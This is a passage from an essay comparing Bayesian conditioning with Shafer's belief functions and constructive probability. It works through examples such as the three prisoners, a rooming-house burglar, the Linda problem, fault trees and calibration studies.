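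The philosopher Rachael Briggs proposed a test to separate Lewis's argument from the one for Reflection. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* replies that the test sets the bar for coherence too high and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. Still, the drinker distrusts her future opinion and wouldn't choose it, whereas the spectator endorses her plan to go down to 0.80. The spectator holds that plan and the rate of 0.90 at the same time, so her views today already conflict.

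### The most accurate plan

Bayesians have another argument that doesn't need a bookmaker. In 2006 the philosophers Hilary Greaves and David Wallace showed that, by a person's present probabilities, conditioning is the plan with the best expected accuracy, as long as she measures accuracy by a strictly proper scoring rule. Take the squared difference between her degree of belief that Curt will win and the truth. On the supposition that the lead grows, she now thinks he will win with probability 0.90. If she plans to believe it to degree 0.90, her expected penalty is

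0.90 × (1 − 0.90)² + 0.10 × 0.90² = 0.09.

If she plans on 0.80, it is

0.90 × (1 − 0.80)² + 0.10 × 0.80² = 0.10.

This is a better argument than Lewis's for someone who cares about truth and never gambles. It also explains why planning to do anything but condition seems perverse, since she would be planning to adopt a degree of belief that she already expects to be less accurate. But she still needs to list in advance everything she might learn, and to have an exact probability of Curt's winning given each possibility. The calculation also compares plans using the probabilities she has before the lead grows. If the lead grows and she finds herself thinking that Curt is overreaching, the calculation reflects only what she used to expect.

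### Evidence that nobody listed

Shafer's main objection is to the assumption that a person can list the possible evidence in advance. *Two Theories of Probability* describes how he got his evidence about the Kansas house. He went into the attic to find out whether a wall was holding up the roof, before it had occurred to him that the two sections might differ in age. He saw odd ends of lumber there and only later realised that they might be old rafters. He crawled under the oak floor to see to the plumbing and found a flimsy footing. He could not have listed these discoveries beforehand, so he had no rates for bets that would be called off unless he made those discoveries. Lewis's argument doesn't apply to him, because no bookmaker could have sold him such bets.

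Most of the Bayesians Shafer discussed this with were not troubled. They told him to imagine someone wise or lucky enough to have foreseen exactly this evidence, but otherwise as ignorant as he had been. That person would need a probability distribution to be coherent and would condition it on the evidence, so Shafer should construct that distribution and do the same.

Shafer didn't object to asking people to use their imagination, but he doubted that they could carry out this exercise. To condition on what he saw under the floor, he would need the probability of seeing it, and this depends on how much detail he includes. A poor footing of some kind might have been fairly probable, but one with that number of blocks, of those sizes and at those distances apart, was extremely improbable. He couldn't say how many of these details had influenced him. Likelihood ratios are easier to judge because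 the irrelevant details tend to cancel, so he thought Bayes's theorem could still help people organise their judgments after the fact.

He also denied that conditioning follows automatically when someone does have a suitable distribution. A person conditions on B when the direct effect of her new evidence is to establish B and nothing else relevant to the problem. *Constructive Probability* describes this as "a matter of judgment, not of fact". She must also judge that nobody chose to tell her this particular news in order to mislead her.

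### Three prisoners

A well-known puzzle shows how much depends on the second judgment. Adam, Ben and Carl are under sentence of death, and the governor has picked one of them at random for a pardon. Adam asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. The jailer, who knows the governor's choice and never lies, says that Ben will. Adam reasons that only he and Carl are left, so his probability of a pardon has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. Yet he knew all along that at least one of the others would die and that the jailer could name him. (The Monty Hall puzzle has the same structure, with a quiz host who opens a door that he knows has no prize behind it.)

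Adam conditioned on the proposition that Ben will die. Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, condition instead on the jailer's saying so. If Carl has the pardon, the jailer must name Ben. If Adam has it, the jailer may name either of the others, so let α be the probability that he names Ben. The probability that Adam has the pardon and the jailer names Ben is α/3, and the probability that Carl has it and the jailer names Ben is 1/3. Adam's new probability is therefore

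(α/3) / (α/3 + 1/3) = α/(1 + α).

If the jailer chooses at random, α is 1/2 and Adam's probability stays at 1/3. If the jailer always names Ben when he can, Adam's probability is 1/2, and if he always names Carl when he can, it is 0. Adam's first calculation would have been right if he had asked whether Ben was going to die and the jailer had said yes. In both conversations he learns that Ben will die, but he should draw different conclusions from them.

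The usual Bayesian response is that Adam should condition on everything he learned, including the fact that he learned it. Shafer (2021), in *On the History and Limitations of Probability Updating*, replies that this concedes his point, because it requires a protocol, which specifies what a person may learn at each stage. Suppose someone will make three yes-or-no observations. There are 8 possible sequences of results and 256 sets of these sequences, each of which is an event. But at any stage she has learned only the results so far, so only 15 of the 256 events can ever sum up her knowledge: one at the start, two after the first observation, four after the second and eight at the end. She will never need to condition on the others, so a rule for updating on any event is an illusion. Shafer thinks that once Bayesians state openly that a person needs a probability model of her whole learning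 process, it becomes obvious that she often can't supply one.

Some leading probabilists accept the first part of Shafer's argument. Aldrich, Dawid and colleagues (2022) credit him with clearly showing that conditional probability needs a well-defined protocol to have a clear interpretation. Bayesians can accept this too, and they can solve the puzzle correctly when they know how the jailer chooses what to say. The second part is harder for them, because outside such puzzles people seldom know how the information they receive was selected.

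### The burglar in the rooming house

Belief functions and lower probabilities each have their own version of conditioning, and Shafer compared the two using a detective story. The police trace a burglar to a rooming house with five roomers. Their evidence supports, to degree 0.95, the conclusion that he is one of the five, but it doesn't point to any roomer in particular. Then roomers 4 and 5 produce airtight alibis. The problem is to determine how strongly the evidence now points to the other three.

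In the language of belief functions, the trace is like a message that has a 0.95 chance of meaning "one of the five" and a 0.05 chance of meaning nothing. The alibis are consistent with both readings, so the chances stay as they were. The first reading, together with the alibis, now means "one of the remaining three", which therefore gets a degree of belief of 0.95. If the alibis had contradicted one of the readings, the detective would have discarded it and rescaled the rest, as Dempster's rule requires. The general formula is

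Bel(A|B) = [Bel(A or not-B) − Bel(not-B)] / [1 − Bel(not-B)].

*The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model* (2013) defends this treatment with a story about three soldiers, one of whom is picked at random to occupy a post. It keeps each soldier's chance at 1/3 when news about the posts arrives, and acknowledges that probabilists might be tempted to update these chances.

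The plain lower probability starts from the same number. The detective considers every distribution that gives the five roomers a total of at least 0.95, and conditions each one on the innocence of roomers 4 and 5. One of these distributions divides 0.95 between roomers 4 and 5 and gives 0.05 to an outsider. Once the alibis rule those two out, this distribution gives the outsider probability 1. So the lower probability that the burglar is one of the other three roomers falls to 0, which is what it would be if the police had never traced anyone to the house.

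Shafer expected everyone to find this unsatisfactory. The natural remedy is to add the judgment that the five roomers are equally likely to be the burglar. Take the case where they have exactly 0.95 between them, or 0.19 each. The remaining three have 0.57, the outsider has 0.05, and conditioning gives the three

0.57 / (0.57 + 0.05) = 0.92.

This is close to the belief function's answer, but it depends on how many roomers there are and how many have alibis.

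| | Belief function | Plain lower probability | With equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five roomers cleared | 0.95 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Four of five cleared | 0.95 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Nineteen of twenty cleared | 0.95 | 0 | 0.49 |

Shafer concluded that people who use lower probabilities still have to assess prior probabilities on weak evidence. Here the detective can appeal to symmetry among the roomers, but in other cases he may find no symmetry, or several that conflict.

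However, the last row also counts against the belief function. If the trace is sound and all twenty roomers are equally suspect, there is only a 1-in-20 chance that the burglar is the one roomer without an alibi. If the burglar is an outsider, it is no surprise that nineteen roomers are innocent. The alibis are therefore evidence against the trace. They cut the odds in its favour from 19 to 1 to 19/20 to 1, which gives the 0.49. The belief function stays at 0.95 until the twentieth roomer produces an alibi, and then drops to 0. Shafer answered such complaints by saying that the detective may always introduce further evidence if he can identify it and judge its value. That is true, but the detective must notice for himself that the number of alibis matters, because the formula doesn't show it.

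As in the prison example, it matters how the detective learns of the alibis. Suppose a landlady who knows the truth always names two innocent roomers, chosen at random. She could do this whether or not the burglar lived in her house, so the detective learns nothing about the trace when she names roomers 4 and 5. A Bayesian who starts with equal chances for the five roomers will then agree with the belief function and give the other three a total probability of 0.95.

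In another version of the story, the police learn from the crime scene that the burglar has type O blood. The belief function gives 0.95 to the proposition that he is a roomer with type O blood. The plain lower probability again falls to 0, but it returns to 0.95 if the detective judges that the burglar's blood type is independent of where he lives. That judgment is much easier to make than the one about equal chances, and the belief function's answer is hard to object to.

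De Finetti's assumption about called-off bets fails for a detective who uses belief functions. Before hearing the alibis, he considers a ticket that pays if the burglar is roomer 1, 2 or 3 and is called off if the burglar is roomer 4 or 5. He may only get his money back if the trace is sound, and he may lose it if the trace is worthless, so under the cautious pricing that goes with belief functions he should pay nothing for the ticket. After the alibis, he will pay 0.95 for a ticket on the same three roomers. He isn't exposed to a sure loss, because he loses nothing by refusing the first bet.

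The prisoners example is worse for him. Fagin and Halpern calculate that if an onlooker starts with 1/3 for each prisoner's pardon and assumes nothing about the jailer's habits, Dempster's rule of conditioning raises Adam's 1/3 to exactly 1/2 when the jailer names Ben and, by symmetry, when he names Carl. So a bookmaker can sell the onlooker a ticket on Adam's death for 2/3 beforehand and a ticket on his pardon for 1/2 afterwards. The onlooker pays 7/6 and gets back 1, whatever happens. Fagin and Halpern explain this result by showing that using the rule amounts to assuming that the jailer names Ben whenever he can if the answer is "Ben", and that he names Carl whenever he can if the answer is "Carl", though no jailer can have both habits.

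They propose to condition belief functions as one conditions lower probabilities, and prove that this always yields another belief function. In the prison, their rule gives Adam a range from 0 to 1/2, which covers every habit the jailer might have. In the rooming house, though, the rule gives 0 again.

Shafer can say that the onlooker should not have applied Dempster's rule. The rule assumes that whoever chose the news did so without regard to the random process behind the earlier evidence, but the jailer looked at the governor's choice before he spoke. This defence is fair, but it means that users of belief functions must think about protocols as carefully as Bayesians do. Gong and Meng (2021), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, find that rival rules for updating imprecise probabilities can give incompatible results and can produce effects, including sure loss, that cannot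 occur with exact probabilities and ordinary conditioning. When the protocol is known, avoiding these effects is a real advantage of the Bayesian method.

### Evidence that is itself uncertain

Conditioning also requires the new evidence to make something certain, and evidence rarely does. Suppose the alibis for roomers 4 and 5 come from a friend of theirs who may be lying. Richard Jeffrey's rule, which lay behind the analysis of Maevius's disappearance, covers such cases. If the evidence changes the probability of B to some new value P′(B) and has no other direct effect, the new probability of A is

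P′(A) = P(A|B) × P′(B) + P(A|not-B) × P′(not-B).

With equal chances among the five roomers, the detective began with a probability of 0.38 that it was roomer 4 or 5. If he lowers this to 0.10 after hearing the friend, the probability that it was one of the other three becomes 0.92 × 0.90 + 0 × 0.10, or 0.83. When P′(B) is 1, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning.

As with the witness at the sea cliff, the detective can't use the rule if the friend's story also changes P(A|B) or P(A|not-B). The rule also doesn't supply the 0.10, which he has to judge directly.

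Loschi, Iglesias and Wechsler (2006), in *Unpredictability, Probability Updating and the Three Prisoners Paradox*, apply Jeffrey's rule and other methods to a prisoner who couldn't predict that he would receive any news. To use Jeffrey's rule, Adam has to judge which possibilities the jailer's answer bears on directly. If he takes it to bear directly only on whether Ben has the pardon, the rule gives him 1/2, as before. If he takes it to bear directly on all three prisoners, he has to supply all three new probabilities himself, and the rule determines none of them.

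In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey counts himself a Bayesian but notes that he isn't one by the definitions of Hacking, Levi and the philosopher Clark Glymour. His rule keeps degrees of belief exact and additive but makes conditioning a special case, suitable when a person is certain of the evidence. His view of conditioning is close to Shafer's, though he would not have given up additivity.

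### Beating the odds

Shafer himself later defended conditioning. *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010) distinguishes two ways to connect degrees of belief with bets. A person can offer to bet at the odds that her degrees of belief define, or she can judge that no strategy for betting at those odds will multiply the money it risks by a large factor. The second way doesn't require her to offer anyone a bet.

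Suppose the spectator makes this judgment about her probabilities and then sees Curt's lead grow. Someone who now bets on Curt at a rate of 0.90 could have made the equivalent bet earlier by combining bets at her original rates into one that was called off unless the lead grew. So if he had a way to multiply his money at the new rates, he would have had one at the old rates too, and she has judged that he had none. Her new rates are therefore as hard to beat as the old ones, provided that nothing else she has learned would help him choose his bets. She can make this last judgment after the news arrives. She needs to have had a probability for the lead's growing, but not a list of everything she might have seen.

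Adam's mistake is easy to recognise by this test. When the jailer named Ben, Adam first calculated even odds on his own pardon. Someone who always waited for the jailer's answer and then bet against Adam's pardon at those odds would win two times out of three. Because the way the news arrived helps such a bettor, Adam should not simply condition on Ben's death.

Only the second interpretation extends to belief functions, where it also supports Dempster's rule. In the case of Betty and the fallen tree, the judgment is that nobody can beat odds of 9 to 1 on her being reliable, and that hearing what she said doesn't help anyone to do so. Hearing it may help if she reports something very unusual.

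The same test shows the detective's mistake in the case of the twenty roomers. If he stays at 0.95, he is claiming that knowing about nineteen alibis would not help anyone beat odds of 19 to 1 on the trace. But if the roomers were equally suspect, a bettor could do very well by betting against such traces only when almost everyone in the house had an alibi. To find out whether the alibis matter, the detective has to ask how much more often he would see them if the trace were wrong than if it were right, which is what a Bayesian would have asked him at the start. But he can settle for a rough answer, and he can ask the question even if he had not expected the alibis.

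## How judgments can be called better or worse without one norm

The detective makes a mistake if he stays at 0.95 after nineteen alibis. A constructive theorist can say so, but a Bayesian may ask on what grounds. If no theory of probability binds everyone, a person who breaks the rules of one language can reply that she was using another. If no existing language allows her numbers, she can invent one that does. People could then report different numbers, and the constructive view would give us no way to say that any of them had reasoned badly. To answer this objection, defenders of the constructive view have to find judgments that are clearly mistaken and explain what is wrong with them without relying on the whole Bayesian norm.

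### Linda the bank teller

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda to people. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. People then ranked eight statements about her by how probable they were, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second statement can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Most people still ranked it higher, an error that Tversky and Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy.

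They then tried a series of what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make people notice the problem.

| Task | Who did it | Share who broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements | Undergraduates | 89% |
| Rank eight statements | Doctoral students in decision science | 85% |
| Say which of the two statements is more probable | Undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate both on a nine-point scale | Undergraduates | 82% |
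| Rate both, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to the first | Undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose one of the two to bet on, for $10 | Undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate both on a nine-point scale | Graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

People may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, but the rating scale should have prevented this, since it makes sense to rate both a class and a part of it. Tversky and Kahneman also gave practising physicians lists of symptoms that a patient might have. On average, 91% of the physicians ranked the combination of an unlikely symptom and a likely one above the unlikely symptom alone. When asked, 60 of 62 said they had taken each symptom to be one of the patient's symptoms, not the only one. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that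 people also often judge "A or B" less likely than one of its parts, and that misreading "or" doesn't explain this.

The rule these people broke is much weaker than the Bayesian norm. It requires only that a proposition get at least as much belief as anything that implies it. Belief functions obey it, because any evidence that Linda is a feminist bank teller is also evidence that she is a bank teller. Lower probabilities obey it too, because every distribution in the set does. Tversky and Kahneman point this out themselves. So the fallacy is no reason to prefer additive degrees of belief to their rivals, and the spectator can condemn it while keeping her degrees of belief of 0.80 that Curt will win and 0.05 that he won't.

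A Bayesian could press the objection by asking why anyone must follow even this weak rule. Someone might say that in her language, a degree of belief measures how well a statement fits the description. People can judge fit. When Tversky and Kahneman asked another group how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class, 85% ranked feminist bank tellers above bank tellers, and that answer was not a mistake.

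But a scale of fit is not a scale of degrees of belief, because no canonical example matches its numbers. If a bag holds balls of several colours and sizes, nobody can have more reason to expect a large red ball than a red one. The difference matters when someone uses the numbers. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a colour sequence of their choice turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which looks more typical of a mostly green die. Of the students playing for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, although it can't turn up unless the shorter one does too.

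Tversky and Kahneman's definition of a fallacy doesn't mention Bayesian theory either. They call a judgment a fallacy when most people who make it would accept, after a suitable explanation, that they had made a real error and should have known better. When 24 physicians were confronted with the answers they had given, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended those answers. By this test the spectator has committed no fallacy, because she can hear the whole case for additivity and still have a reply.

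But agreement can't be the whole standard, since bad arguments also persuade people. Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students an argument for each answer to the Linda problem, and 65% found the argument from resemblance more convincing. The argument from inclusion is still better, because "Linda is a bank teller" is true whenever "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" is true, however much she resembles a feminist.

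### Coherent mistakes

People can also make serious mistakes without breaking any rule of probability. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, studied diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. They asked college students to imagine 100 occasions on which a car wouldn't start and estimate how many belonged to each branch. The full diagram had six branches for specific causes, including the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and mischief, and a seventh for all other problems. Two other groups saw versions without three of the six specific branches.

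Students who saw the full diagram of reasons a car might not start put 7.8% of the failures under "all other problems". One pruned version left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and the full group's answers imply that "other" should have risen to 46.8%. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report in *Facts vs. Fears* that it only doubled, and that students assigned most of the missing failures to the branches they could see. A second study gave the same result, and also found that people who saw a pruned diagram thought it less likely that a car would fail to start.

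Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience did almost as badly as the students. A mechanic may remember past repairs by system, but this doesn't help him notice when a system is missing. In a later experiment, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't correct fully for what had been left out.

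The researchers had told everyone to make their estimates sum to 100, so each student's numbers were additive. A Bayesian who checks only for coherence would find nothing wrong with any of them. We know something is wrong because the groups answered the same question differently, and the only relevant difference between them was the diagram.

People who show the effect may have a partial excuse. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested credibility as one of three explanations. A student might reasonably assume that whoever drew the diagram had included the main problems, and treat its layout as evidence about cars. A mechanic has less need to do so, because he has seen many cars that wouldn't start.

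Tversky and Kahneman found a similar mistake with words. They asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. The median answers were 13.4 and 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Each person answered only one of the questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. The estimates differed because "ing" words are easier to think of. In a minute, students could list an average of 6.4 of them, but only 2.9 words with "n" as the sixth letter.

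A critic can also object to the evidence itself. Slovic and colleagues report that people thought homicide killed about as many Americans as stroke, when stroke killed about 11 times as many. Two newspapers on opposite coasts carried about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, though disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Someone who learned about causes of death from such papers could have beliefs that are coherent but wrong. To show her the error, a critic has to tell her where her examples came from.

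### Does it help to divide a question?

The pruned diagrams show that how a design divides a question can change the answer. The abstract of *Fault trees* also reports that people judged a branch more important when the diagram showed it as two separate branches. Adding detail throughout the diagram had only small effects.

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such effects. They held that people judge the probability of a description of an event, not of the event itself. A person finds some amount of support, s, for each of two rival descriptions, and her probability for the first is its share of the total:

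P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

Naming the specific ways something could happen, which Tversky and Koehler called unpacking, tends to increase its support. Suppose a spectator finds 8 units of support for "Curt wins" and 2 for "Curt doesn't win". Her probability that he wins is 8/10, or 0.80. We then ask her to compare his winning with "Curt collapses, or Cowan catches him, or the referee disqualifies him". If these reminders raise the support for his losing to 3 units, her probability that he wins falls to 8/11, or about 0.73, even though she hasn't learned anything about the race.

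According to *Support Theory*, people's probabilities for two rival descriptions sum to 1, but when they judge several parts of an event separately, the parts usually sum to more than the whole. This conflicts with the Bayesian rules. Belief functions don't fit it either, because they give the whole at least as much as the sum of its parts. Anyone who uses belief functions should still expect to overrate the parts she has named.

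She should also expect to underrate whatever she hasn't thought of. The language of belief functions made it easy for Shafer to reserve 0.2 for other explanations of the stubs in his attic, but the students with pruned diagrams made the same kind of allowance, and theirs was much too small.

In a report on his research, Tversky wrote that perhaps the main finding that calls for a constructive approach is that people's choices depend on how researchers ask for them. But this finding is also a problem for the constructive view, because the number a person constructs may depend more on the wording of the question than on her evidence. She can guard against this by asking herself the question in more than one way and looking for a reason when the answers differ.

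Dividing a question can also prevent mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students made it higher. When another group first estimated the percentage of men over 55, 31% made this error. When students estimated the number of men out of 100 instead of a percentage, 25% made it. With both changes, 11% did.

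The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer concluded from results like these that many supposed biases can be "made to disappear" by asking about frequencies. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, reviews the dispute that followed and sympathises with Gigerenzer's programme but not with his wish to discredit the original findings. Some psychologists go further and hold a view, described in *Naive probability* (2015), that probabilities are frequencies and so don't apply to unique events. On that view, no answer to the question about Linda broke a rule of probability, because the question was about one particular person. But people still preferred a statement that can't be true unless the other is, and we can see that without thinking about frequencies.

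These experiments support some designs over others, but they don't show that dividing a question is always better. Listing the parts of an event may inflate its judged probability, while asking about a whole class before a part of it makes people notice that the class contains the part. Tversky and Kahneman thought that breaking a problem down and calculating gave "some protection" against errors, but that nobody could do without intuition except in problems of random sampling.

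### Checking judgments against what happens

A person is well calibrated if about 80% of the things she believes to degree 0.8 are true, and similarly for other degrees. Researchers can check this whenever she judges many questions with known answers. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right.

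| Odds they gave | Share right if well calibrated | Share actually right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 87% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | 99.9999% or more | 90% |

People did somewhat better after a lecture on probability and odds, but the answers they gave odds of 50 to 1 or more were still right only 83% of the time. In other studies, most people were eager to bet on their odds and lost a good deal of money, which the researchers gave back.

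Calibration can also show that one Bayesian design is worse than another. Suppose an analyst wants a client's probability distribution for next year's sales. She can begin with the median, the figure that sales are equally likely to exceed or fall below, and then divide each half in the same way. Shafer and Tversky report that this produced distributions that were too narrow in a series of experiments, the first by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa in 1969. Decision analysts therefore proposed beginning with the highest and lowest plausible figures and asking what could push sales beyond them. Both designs yield coherent probabilities, so the reason to prefer the second comes from their results.

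Good calibration is not enough to make someone a good judge. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish one day from another. A scoring rule such as Brier's gives a better score to a forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones.

Belief functions need a different test. Someone who gives a proposition a degree of belief of 0.8 claims that her evidence supports it at least that strongly, so a critic can fault her if such propositions turn out to be true less than 80% of the time, but not if they do so more often. She could always pass this test by giving every proposition a degree of belief of 0, so her critics must also ask whether her evidence supports higher degrees of belief. *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory* distinguishes the weight of someone's evidence for a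 claim from the probability that the claim is true, and notes that people assess the latter against the truth. We therefore can't judge from outcomes alone whether she has weighed her evidence well.

None of these tests can show from a single case whether a judgment was good. Seven internationally known engineers once predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have missed by chance only once in 128 times. But they were judging the same embankment and may have shared one wrong assumption, so their misses are closer to one failure than to seven separate ones.

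The spectator has only one race to judge, but a critic can still check parts of her analysis. She assumed that about one swimmer in five has to slow down in the second half of a long race, which the critic could check against the league's records. The critic could also look up how often Curt has finished a race that he started fast. There is no obvious record for testing her other judgments, such as how much his rivalry with the freshman matters. For these, Shafer and Tversky would have us evaluate "the cogency of the whole process".

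### Repairing incoherent judgments

Bayesians think that incoherence is useful to notice even in a single case, because it shows a person that she has to revise her judgments. One method of revision that Lindley, Tversky and Brown proposed treats the numbers she states as imperfect measurements of coherent probabilities that she really has. Similarly, if a surveyor measures the angles of a triangular field as 61, 58 and 64 degrees, they sum to 183 instead of 180, and if he trusts all three equally, he subtracts one degree from each.

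The same method would change the spectator's numbers to 0.875 and 0.125, the nearest additive pair. If she trusted one judgment more than the other, the method would change that one less.

The surveyor's correction makes sense because the field had three definite angles before he measured them. Whether the spectator had a definite probability before she judged the race is part of the dispute. Lindley was confident that people have such probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman quote his remark that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out", and say they don't share his optimism. Their experiments gave them little reason to think that people have a coherent system of beliefs with some error added. Lindley, Tversky and Brown also described an approach that doesn't need hidden probabilities, in which an outside observer uses the person's statements as evidence to revise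 his own probabilities. This may serve the observer well, but it doesn't make the person's own judgments more coherent.

A Bayesian can give up the assumption that people have hidden numerical probabilities and still say that conflicting judgments need repair. That is right when the person meant them as judgments in the same language about the same evidence, though coherence alone doesn't show which one to change. If someone gives 0.3 to Linda's being a feminist bank teller and 0.2 to her being a bank teller, Tversky and Kahneman's explanation that people tend to overrate outcomes that fit the description is more helpful, because it gives that person a reason to start by lowering the first number.

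### Ideals that nobody can reach

Bayesians accept that nobody is coherent about everything. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that bias and incoherence do "not diminish the normative force" of principles such as Bayesian updating and maximising expected utility, though they make these principles harder to apply. They claimed only that people's errors don't refute a norm, which is compatible with Tversky and Shafer's decision, a few months earlier, to set aside whether any theory was normative.

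Bayesians can draw a good analogy with chess. Nobody can play perfectly, but perfect play is well defined, and a move that throws away a won position is a mistake even if no human could have seen why. Shafer's claim that an ideal is empty unless it suits our needs and capabilities seems too strong, because an ideal we cannot reach can still determine what counts as an error.

In chess, however, the rules define winning, and both players accept them. There is no such agreement that the spectator should try to approximate additive degrees of belief. The Bayesian has to argue that she should, and he can't do so by observing that ideals may be out of reach.

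Shafer's remark is more persuasive as practical advice. A chess coach who only tells his pupils to play perfectly does not help them, and neither does an adviser who only tells the spectator to adopt the probabilities an ideal agent would have with her evidence. Both have to offer methods that people can carry out, and some of those methods are better than others. A user of the Bayesian language can still check for coherence, among other things.

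### What a critic can ask

Shafer and Tversky thought that we often can't tell how good a design is until we have at least partly carried it out. Then we can see how well we could answer its questions, whether they captured insights we already had, and whether they gave us new ones. We can judge an analysis in any language this way.

The decision analysts Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein give the example of a company that expected high demand for a new product but got a slightly unfavourable result in a test market. The company then revised its forecast to low demand, even though earlier market tests had predicted sales poorly. A critic can say that the company gave the test too much weight because it was recent and specific. The suggested remedy is a conditioning design that treats the test as the new evidence. The company can accept this as a better way to weigh the test without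 agreeing that all rational judgment must be Bayesian.

On the constructive view, people who make probability judgments can be wrong about their evidence, choose unsuitable comparisons, count the same evidence twice or break the rules of the language they are using. We criticise other arguments in much the same way. A historian doesn't need a set of axioms for historical reasoning to show that a colleague relied on a forged letter or ignored a rival explanation.

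This answers the charge that anything goes, but it allows more disagreement than a Bayesian would like. The spectator's Bayesian analysis gives 0.88 for Curt and 0.12 against him, while the belief-function analysis gives 0.79 and 0.06. A critic may check every step of both analyses and find no mistake. Shafer and Tversky would accept both results as answers in different languages.
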